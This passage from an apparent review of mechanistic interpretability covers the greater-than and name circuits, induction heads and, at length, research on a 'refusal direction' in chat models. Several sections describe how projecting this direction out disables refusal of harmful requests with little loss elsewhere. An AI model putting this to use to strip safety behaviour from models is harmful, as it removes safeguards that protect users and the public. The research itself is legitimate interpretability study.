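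The greater-than circuit failed all three tests. The researchers could delete about half of its connections without making it less faithful, compared with about 20% for the indirect-object identification circuit. Some of the extra connections may come from the ACDC reconstruction they used, which connects every member of one group to every member of the next.

The circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) found a greater-than circuit by a different method and compared it with 100 random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The random circuits had a negative probability difference on average and almost no cutoff.

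*Beyond Patching* (2026) compares the heads that GPT-2 small uses across several tasks and reports that some of those specialised for greater-than also help to choose pronouns. The model seems to rely on heads that mainly serve other tasks to choose pronouns, rather than on a separate group of heads.

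## The refusal direction

The fourth well-known localisation links refusal to a direction in the residual stream, rather than to a set of components like induction heads, name movers or the greater-than circuit. In refusal, a chat model (a language model trained further to follow instructions) declines a request and usually gives a reason.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and the smallest is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 small.

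### Removing the direction and adding it

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual stream over each set. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English, but keeps every average difference between them, which could include topic and wording as well as refusal. Each combination of layer and token position gives its own difference, and the researchers chose one per model based on its effects on separate prompts.

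One test of whether the direction is necessary for refusal removed it by projection at every layer and token position. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far less often without the direction. A second test, of whether the direction is sufficient, added its vector, r, at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too.

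One of the harmless requests was for three benefits of yoga for physical health. Gemma 7B normally answers with a list that includes flexibility, strength and less back pain. When the refusal direction was added, it declined to describe the benefits because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and warned about the strain of the poses. The reply included a reason that suits yoga, so it was more than a stock phrase.

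The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method can misclassify unusual or incoherent replies, so in the removal experiment they also used a separate model to classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics chat models refuse to discuss.

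These small side effects also make the arbitrary choice of zero for the projection less worrying. If zero were a very unnatural value, performance on ordinary tasks should have dropped more.

### Many components, one direction

Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so all layers share one vector space, and a direction measured at one layer can be removed at any other. But the result doesn't show which heads or MLPs determine that a request should be refused. The equivalent for the name movers would be finding the signal that steers them away from "John" without finding the heads that produce it.

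The sufficiency test can't fill this gap, because adding r bypasses whatever the earlier layers normally compute.

Arditi and colleagues looked for the sources of the signal in one model, Qwen 1.8B, by measuring how much each head writes along the direction at the last token of the prompt. The eight heads that write most on harmful requests normally attend to the request, as one would expect if they collect information from it.

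Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives a fuller count for OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and finds that many components write to its single refusal direction. The count is based on how much each head writes to that direction, rather than how much it writes overall, at the position where the reply begins. The leading head accounts for 11.7% of the total across heads, the top ten for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs contribute another 38% of what arrives at that position.

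Spreading the work over dozens of heads would seem to invite self-repair, which nearly hid the name movers' contribution in GPT-2 small. Removing a direction at every layer should leave less room for it than removing a head. Suppose that a head in layer 10 adds 6 along r, and that a head in layer 14 adds 5 if the first contribution is missing:

| Intervention | Extent along r after layer 14 |
|---|---|
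| Remove the layer-10 head | 5 |
| Project out r after layer 10 only | 5 |
| Project out r after every layer | 0 |

In the last case, the layer-14 head may still respond, but the next projection deletes what it writes, so the model could compensate only through other directions. This is an inference from how the operation works. A direct test would compare removal at one layer with removal at all layers while tracking what later components write.

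One experiment is relevant here but inconclusive. Reblitz-Richardson projected the refusal direction out of OLMo-3 at the output of layer 16 alone, and the model still refused. Out of 100 harmful requests, 17 refusals turned into answers, but 33 answers turned into refusals. Removing random directions at the same layer changed none of the outcomes. A different form of removal, which also altered only one layer, did stop the model refusing, so leaving the other layers untouched can't be the whole reason refusals survived. Compensation also wouldn't explain why so many new refusals appeared.

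### Other languages and other reasons to refuse

Removing a refusal direction computed from English prompts also makes models refuse less in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests translated into 13 other languages, and refusals fell in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked across languages. These results suggest that the direction isn't tied to English, as it would be if it only raised the score of "Sorry" as the first word of the reply.

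The refusal directions from different languages are roughly parallel, which explains why they are interchangeable. Since refusals begin with different words in different languages, the shared direction must represent something more general than a particular opening word. Outside English, however, harmful and harmless requests are often less clearly separated in the residual stream, so the mechanism can be the same across languages but receive a weaker signal in some of them.

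Refusal varies more with the reason for refusing. A chat model may also decline because a question is incomplete, because it lacks the ability, or because the request assumes that it has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) distinguished eleven kinds of refusal, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They computed a direction for each kind, mainly in Gemma-2-9B, by contrasting prompts that call for that kind of refusal with prompts the model should answer.

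They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. Directions for safety or policy refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common refusal signal than it looks. For ten of the eleven kinds, the researchers subtracted the average over the same pool of harmless prompts. Let a and b be the average positions of two kinds of refused prompt and c that of the harmless pool, all measured from a common centre. If the three have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then

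cosine of (a − c) and (b − c) = (c · c) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

The two kinds of refusal in this example have nothing in common, and the similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same c. Real averages won't be this tidy, but the example shows why the directions' effects matter more than the angles between them.

Joad and colleagues added each direction at increasing strength and ran the models on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. As the strength increased, the models refused more prompts of both kinds. The trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals was nearly the same for all the directions, although those for missing information or abilities took effect somewhat more gradually.

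In this experiment, the choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused. Some directions led the model to cite a policy, while others led it to ask for missing details or gently change the subject.

Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Projecting out the direction for safety refusals at every layer largely eliminated refusals of that kind, but the models still declined about 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond their abilities or based on treating them as human. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds weakened every kind of refusal. The original result is therefore best understood as localising refusal on safety grounds, with other kinds relying partly on something else.

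Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for these shared and separate mechanisms. For each kind of refusal, they selected the autoencoder features that were active more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered. Many features recurred across kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others were specific to particular topics or styles.

The researchers examined only the token just before the reply, where the model is already about to refuse or answer. The shared features may therefore reflect the start of a refusal more than the recognition of a reason to refuse. They acknowledge that earlier positions could give different results.

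### Harmfulness as a separate direction

Gemma's warning about yoga is consistent with either a direction that represents danger or one that represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so averages over the two kinds of request can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied the exceptions, in which a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

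They read the residual stream at two positions. One is the last token of the user's request, and the other is the last of the fixed tokens that the chat format places between the request and the reply. Both positions come after the whole request, so both can hold information about all of it. At each position they calculated

score = cosine with the average refused harmful request − cosine with the average answered harmless request

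A positive score means that the vector is closer to the first group. On average, the exceptions fell on opposite sides at the two positions:

| Request | At the end of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

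The vector at the end of the request mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the vector just before the reply mostly reflects whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, the vector before the reply shows this pattern only in later layers. All three models refused harmful requests less often when the fixed tokens were missing, which suggests that part of the refusal signal forms at those tokens. Arditi and colleagues computed their directions from the same tokens, so "refusal direction" may be the right name.

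Zhao and colleagues then looked for causal evidence. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to an ordinary harmless request makes the model refuse it, so this experiment can't distinguish them. They therefore took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". The answer should become affirmative if a direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, but stay "No" if it only pushes the model towards the wording of a refusal.

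The harmfulness direction changed the model's answers from "No" to affirmative ones, while the refusal direction usually left them at "No". The second result is less informative, because a direction with no effect on this task would also leave the answers unchanged. The case for two separate directions therefore depends heavily on the harmfulness direction changing the model's judgement.

Attempts to reproduce that effect in other models have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson reports that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it first appeared to reverse 23% but reversed none in a repeat that matched the size of the added vector and included random directions for comparison.

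Harmfulness may still feed into refusal even if a separate direction represents it. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by copying activations between the two requests in each of 23 closely matched pairs, one harmful and one harmless, and measuring how far the model's position along the refusal direction moved. Copying the full activations moved it by 0.083 on average. Copying only the part along the harm direction moved it by 0.026, and copying a random part of similar size moved it by less than 0.001. Harmfulness thus accounts for about a third of the effect in this model. These shifts are internal and do not show how often the model's replies would have changed.

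### Several directions that affect the same behaviour

A direction computed from averages may not be the only one that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Adding a direction had to cause refusal, and removing it had to suppress refusal without much changing replies to harmless requests.

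They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone is built from vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. It contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … with no λ below zero

The coefficients can't be negative because reversing a vector that promotes refusal would work against refusal. In a two-dimensional cone with basis vectors b₁ and b₂, 0.6 b₁ + 0.8 b₂ should affect refusal, and so should any other combination of the two with non-negative coefficients.

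The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened sooner in smaller models. They suggest that a larger residual stream has room for more refusal directions. The stream has 5,120 numbers per position in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

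A cone of refusal directions does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model has only one refusal signal, along r = (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request gives x = (6, 8), whose projection onto r is 10. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 8) and reduces the projection to 6.4. Removing the second instead leaves (6, 0) and reduces it to 3.6. The two coordinate directions are at right angles, and removing either one weakens refusal, even though the model has only one refusal signal.

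Choosing a new direction at right angles to the original avoids this overlap within a layer, but later layers can still make one depend on the other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two directions at right angles, the residual stream's similarity to the other fell in later layers. Other components had evidently used the first signal to produce the second.

They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the residual stream's cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that were nearly independent, in this sense, of the original direction and of one another, and that still affected refusal much more than random directions did. The directions found later had weaker effects.

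In Gemma-2-2B, removing these independent directions together reduced refusal further with each direction added, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original direction alone. Removing several average-difference directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is the best evidence that the new directions capture more than one signal.

If refusal has several independent sources, the large effect of removing one direction is surprising. One explanation may be that the signals add up and the model refuses when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that three signals contribute 4, 2 and 2, and refusal requires at least 5. Removing the largest leaves 4, so the model answers. Removing one of the smaller signals leaves 6, so it still refuses, but removing both leaves 4 and it answers. One direction could therefore be necessary for refusal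 without being its only source.

The new directions may also be less separate than they appear in the test. The researchers optimised them all using the same target replies, which they had produced by adding or removing the original direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. Their measure of independence also uses only the last token position. An optimised direction can control a behaviour while normally playing little part in it, although the researchers showed that some input text weakens the signal along one of these directions.

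The search results are also evidence that the average difference contains more than a refusal signal. Removing an optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than removing the original one did. In Gemma-2-9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 when the optimised direction was removed, and to 52.8 when the original was removed. Some of the damage attributed to removing refusal therefore probably came from removing other information that lay along the original direction.

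### GPT-OSS-20B

The clearest exception so far is GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. Reblitz-Richardson computed refusal directions at the end of the prompt, at the last token of the reasoning, and as an average over the reasoning. Removing the end-of-prompt direction reversed very few refusals, and removing the last-token direction reversed none. Removing the averaged direction stopped most refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

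The last case would have counted as a success under a measure based only on refusal phrases. Zero ablation can be misleading in the same way.

Reblitz-Richardson calls both this result and the count of heads in OLMo-3 "distributed refusal", but refusal is distributed in a different sense in each model. In OLMo-3, many heads write to a direction that researchers can remove, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B none of the three directions controlled refusal cleanly. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the GPT-OSS-20B result to refusal being spread across the written reasoning. That is plausible, since later tokens can attend to a conclusion written early in the reasoning. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other models in its size, training and use of separate groups of MLPs for different tokens, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

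Removal doesn't work equally well in ordinary chat models either. In the same work, removing one direction eliminated refusal of held-out harmful requests in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B but only about halved it in Llama-3.1-8B. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on 48 moral-judgement questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. The direction seems to carry information that Llama also uses for moral judgement. These experiments altered a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, so the weaker effect on refusal may be partly due to the method.

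The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is evidence against a single refusal direction in that model, but it is less conclusive than a success would be, because all three candidates were differences between averages. The concept cones show that optimisation can find effective directions that averaging does not find.

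## What the tasks had in common

Researchers wrote three of the four tasks themselves, using repeated lists, sentences with two names and sentences with two years. The fourth, refusal, is a behaviour that developers deliberately train into chat models, and researchers studied it with ordinary requests.

The table compares features that might have made localisation possible. The entries for repeated sequences come from later experiments because Olsson and colleagues zeroed heads, which required no contrast prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested GPT-2 small on repeated lists of names. Their contrast prompts put new names in each copy to break the repetition.

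| Task | Answer | Rule | What the contrast removes | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | One token from the prompt | Copy what came next last time | The repetition | 100% correct on the simplest lists |
| Indirect object | One token from the prompt | Choose the name that occurs once | Which name occurs twice | Right name preferred on 99.3% of prompts |
| Greater-than | Any of several two-digit tokens | Choose an ending above the start year | The last two digits of the start year | Probability difference of 81.7% |
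| Refusal | A whole reply | Decline harmful requests | Every average difference between harmful and harmless requests | Nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused |

### Short answers, matched prompts and simple rules

Searching backwards from the output works well when the answer is one token. The token's score splits into contributions from components at a single position, so researchers know where to start. In a longer answer, each token has its own score and depends on the tokens before it.

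Researchers often choose tasks for their single-token answers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* studies indirect-object identification partly because its single-token answer makes success easy to score. Rai and colleagues tested addition only in Llama-3.1-8B, which represents two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens.

In ordinary chat models, the residual stream just before the reply already mostly reflects whether the model will refuse, even though the reply itself can be long. The clearest exception, GPT-OSS-20B, reasons in writing before it replies. For tracing a behaviour to one component, it may therefore matter less that the answer is short than that it is determined at one position.

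General in-context learning fits this pattern less well. Olsson and colleagues' measure uses predictions of whatever token comes 500th in an ordinary text, so the right answer varies from text to text and no single rule produces it. The evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability is strong only in small attention-only models.

Closely matched prompts help researchers determine what a component does as well as whether it matters. Harmful and harmless requests are only loosely matched. Comparing the model's average activations on each set was therefore enough to find a direction that controls refusal, but not enough to tell whether that direction represents harm or refusal.

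The contribution of a simple rule is less clear, because a model can give the answers the rule predicts without following it. Researchers can test whether the model follows the rule by changing the prompt so that the rule and other methods would give different answers.

### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues describe the name circuit as a procedure that finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. If both names occur twice, no name remains. To test such cases, they inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the clause where John gives something away. In control prompts, the middle sentence was about John instead.

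| Prompt | Logit difference | Probability of right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the drop in performance comes from repeating "Mary", as expected from the circuit, and not from the extra sentence itself. However, the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than three quarters of the prompts, which the three-step procedure can't explain.

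Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how it does so. They used 200 prompts for each version of the task and compared the logit differences of the full model and the original 26-head circuit:

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
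| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the model when "Mary" is repeated, but only because the test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, including the connections that would carry information about the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Those heads then detect only the repeated "John", and the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from that name. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to the second "John" in the isolated circuit.

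Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and no important new ones, but they had to add 10 connections to the original 110 for each additional "Mary". With these connections, the circuit recovered 76% to 80% of the model's logit difference.

The heads behave similarly on both kinds of prompt, but the connections included in the circuit depend on the prompt format. The original circuit could omit connections from a second "Mary" because none of the original prompts contained one.

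The added connections do not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues partly explained this choice by finding that head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads, responds mostly to whichever name appears first. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when that name is the right answer. The original templates use both orders equally, so averaging over them hides this difference.

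### Other versions of the same task

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect-object identification depended strongly on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M were more sensitive to small changes in wording. The attention heads received different signals in different groups of prompts. Across translations of the task, the models reused many components, but the signals between those components often differed.

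Rai and colleagues made a broader comparison in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote several versions of each task, searched for a circuit for each one and tested that circuit on another version. They counted a circuit as failing if it did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than random variation would explain.

| Task | Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
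|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |

The perfect result for repeated sequences fits the idea that induction is a general mechanism. But the comparison favours induction, because the versions of the repeated-sequence task differed only in how much of the preceding text the model had to match. The versions of the name task differed in the number and order of names, in grammar, and in whether letters replaced the names. One asked the model to complete "John was given a drink by", where the missing name is the giver's instead of the recipient's.

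Circuits that failed to transfer still shared some connections. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred, compared with 0.54 when both did.

Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit on a mixture of two tasks, addition and the question about boxes. In Llama, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, on a scale where the full model scores 1. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit can therefore be faithful on a set of prompts even if the model handles them in different ways. This could also happen with prompts that researchers regard as one task.

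*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different templates for the same task produced circuits with little overlap. It argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because anyone can always write another template.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports less discouraging results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On tasks where the model rates text, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts did. Renaming the labels in the prompt reduced the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. Some words evidently affect the circuit much more than others, as "and" does in the name task.

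### Where the greater-than circuit misfires

Hanna and colleagues tried the year circuit on three other kinds of prompt that call for a larger number. The model gave a probability difference of at least 69% on all of them. The researchers then replaced everything outside the original circuit and measured how much of the performance remained:

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
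| A price range for a luxury good, from $1732 to $17… | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | 67.8% |

The circuit recovered 89% on the original sentences and about as much or more on the two rewordings. For the number sequence, the model also uses MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding them to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%.

The model also uses the circuit on some prompts where it leads to wrong answers. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the correct endings are 32 or below, but the model favours larger ones. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which should count down. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model repeats "32" and relies on a different set of heads and MLPs.

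The model seems to use the circuit when the text looks like a range of numbers, whether or not a larger number makes sense. "Greater than" describes the results on the original task well, but it overstates what the mechanism can do. Hanna and colleagues call this part of their work mainly qualitative, so it remains uncertain exactly when the model uses the circuit.

### The name circuit in a different task

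GPT-2 medium also uses parts of the name circuit for a task with no names in it. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, the prompt gives a solved example and then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 belong to both, including heads that detect repetition and heads that copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly between these two stages. In the name task, inhibition heads signal to the copying heads which name to avoid, whereas in the colour task, three other heads signal to them which object the question is about.

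GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours in the question but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. The researchers therefore forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, or to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours.

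The improvement shows that the copying heads respond to inhibition in a new task much as they do in the original one. It does not show that the model could nearly find the answer on its own, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The experiment also suggests that researchers can trace how a model attempts a task even when it performs the task unreliably, although here they already had the name circuit as a guide.

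Overlap alone would be weaker evidence, because even unrelated tasks can share components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six of Li and Subramani's tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. This problem affects the colour study less because it compared only attention heads and tested how they interact. The study also found essentially no overlap between the name and greater-than circuits, so not every pair of tasks uses the same heads.

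### Addition and factual recall

Addition meets the same conditions as the successful tasks. The rule is simple, the answer can be a single token, and a prompt with different numbers provides a contrast. Llama-3.1-8B also gets about 97% of simple sums right. If these conditions were enough, addition should have a mechanism as easy to describe as the one for names.

According to Rai and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues, shows that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one unified algorithm. Many partial rules, each useful for some sums, together produce the right answer. So a model may not use a simple mechanism for a task that people do with a simple rule.

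Addition may still be located in a specific part of the model. In Rai and colleagues' tests, a circuit with 5% of Llama's connections scored 0.92. That circuit is still large, with about 50,000 of the model's roughly one million connections.

Li and Subramani found that the circuit for addition was more task-specific than the one for indirect-object identification. For each pair of tasks, they removed the components that belonged to only one of the two circuits. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For indirect-object identification and the remaining tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task they belonged to.

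Their tests used larger and newer models than GPT-2 small and set components to zero, so they don't contradict the original name circuit. But they make it hard to treat addition simply as a task that resists localisation. Researchers can find parts that addition depends on, but it is difficult to explain briefly what those parts do.

The greater-than circuit has much the same problem, because many neurons in its MLPs each contribute part of the computation. Greater-than therefore seems closer to addition than to copying a name, although researchers usually count it as a success.

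Factual recall differs in another way. A prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" has a short answer and an easily matched contrast, but no rule connects the Colosseum with Rome, so the model has to store the fact. According to Rai and colleagues, *Summing Up the Facts*, by Chughtai and colleagues (2024), found that several independent mechanisms add to the answer. Self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues measured on factual prompts, also makes it harder to trace recall to a single component.

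Model editing is a separate way to test whether researchers have located a fact. If one weight matrix holds the fact, changing that matrix should change the fact and little else. Meng and colleagues (2022) developed an editing method of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Li and Subramani warn that such edits may affect other behaviours if many tasks use the same matrices. They also cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase and colleagues (2023), as evidence that finding a causally important place does not straightforwardly show where to edit. An ablation can show that a fact passes through a component on its way to the output without showing that the component stores it.

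### Tasks chosen because they looked tractable

The successful tasks were alike partly because of how researchers chose them. Wang and colleagues picked indirect-object identification because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". Hanna and colleagues built a simple mathematical task because GPT-2 small has limited abilities. Rai and colleagues tested models only on tasks they performed with reasonable accuracy.

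These are sensible choices for a first study, but they make it impossible to identify the necessary conditions from successes alone. Suppose researchers attempt 20 tasks with one-token answers, succeed with four, and never attempt one with a long answer. Every success then has a one-token answer, whether or not long answers are harder. If the 16 failures go unpublished, readers can't even tell that most attempts failed.

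Refusal is less open to this objection because it is a practical behaviour of chat models rather than a puzzle written to have a neat solution. This makes it the best counterexample among the four to the idea that localisation requires a one-token answer or closely matched prompts. But the refusal result is much less detailed than the name circuit.

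## How architecture and training produced compact mechanisms

A model could spread even a simple rule over most of its parts, so a simple task doesn't guarantee a compact mechanism. The architecture limits how the parts can combine, and training determines which combinations develop. Induction heads provide the best evidence on both, because they form in transformers small enough for researchers to train repeatedly, changing one thing each time.

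### Why attention-only models suit ablation

In a transformer without MLPs, the main complication is that each head's attention weights depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues point out that if these weights are frozen, as Olsson and colleagues froze them in their ablations, the model is linear apart from the final rescaling. Each head then multiplies earlier vectors by a fixed matrix and adds the results in fixed proportions.

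For a two-layer model, let x stand for the initial vectors, and H₁ and H₂ for the combined action of the heads in each layer. The first layer turns x into x + H₁x. The second adds H₂ applied to that sum, so the final residual stream is

x + H₁x + H₂x + H₂H₁x

The term x contains information only about the current token, so it can't contribute to in-context learning. H₁x and H₂x are sums over heads. Only H₂H₁x depends on two heads at once, because in it a head copies something that an earlier head has already copied. Elhage and colleagues found that this term tends to matter little in small two-layer models, so removing two heads together does about as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

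When attention heads feed into an MLP neuron, the effects of removing each head separately may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose a neuron passes on only the part of its input above 1, and heads A and B each send it 1. Its output is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing either head reduces the output to 0, so each head appears to be responsible for all of it, and the separate effects add up to twice the actual output. If the neuron's output instead levels off at 1, removing either head alone changes nothing, so neither head appears to contribute.

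Ordinary transformers still keep attention heads fairly separate. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands, so different heads can easily write to different parts of it. What they write stays there until a later layer deletes it. Neurons are more crowded, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

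This may be why the name task was traced to three heads that write the answer, while the greater-than computation involves many neurons within a single MLP. But localisation doesn't require a model without MLPs, because the name movers, the greater-than circuit and the refusal direction were all found in models with MLPs.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues examined snapshots from throughout training and found that in-context learning develops abruptly. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the drop in loss from token 50 to token 500 grows from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stays roughly constant for the rest of training. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.)

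Induction heads form during the same period of training, except in one-layer models, which never form them and never develop much in-context learning.

The models also begin to make the mistakes that induction would cause. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they become better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

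Olsson and colleagues checked whether the dataset or the training settings caused the change. Small models trained only on books also went through it, so it does not depend on one dataset. The researchers found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain it. This is less certain for the small models, which changed at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, because their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion.

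The shared timing doesn't prove that induction heads cause the improvement. Other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers may become learnable at the same time, and larger models have room for more of them. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative explanation. Above some size, the other mechanisms could together contribute more than induction heads do. The timing is also measured less precisely in the large models, which have about 15 snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

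### Giving a one-layer model the missing information

A one-layer model lacks induction heads because its heads can't tell which token came before the one they attend to. Olsson and colleagues supplied this information by changing the keys, the vectors that a head compares with its query to decide where to attend. In their "smeared key" models, the new key at position j is a mixture of two ordinary keys:

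new key at j = σ(α) × k_j + (1 − σ(α)) × k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ turns into a share between 0 and 1. This σ is unrelated to the rescaling factor of the same name.

Suppose a head has learned to build each new key from 0.1 of the current word's key and 0.9 of the previous word's, and that matching "blue" with "blue" gives a score of 6. At the end of the sequence "hat blue cat red blue", "cat" scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 because its new key is mostly that of the "blue" before it. Each "blue" scores 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the other words score 0. Softmax then gives "cat" 97.5% of the attention, and the head can copy it without help from an earlier layer.

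With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The one-layer result partly answers the objection about other mechanisms. A one-layer model has no later heads to use the output of earlier heads, so its improvement can't come from a general ability to combine layers.

However, the change makes any attention pattern based on the preceding token easier to learn, including patterns looser than exact matching. The researchers tested it only in models with one or two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which leaves open what else contributes in large models.

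### Holding parts fixed during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why the change is so sudden. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two, for which the model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising which label belonged to which character did not help.

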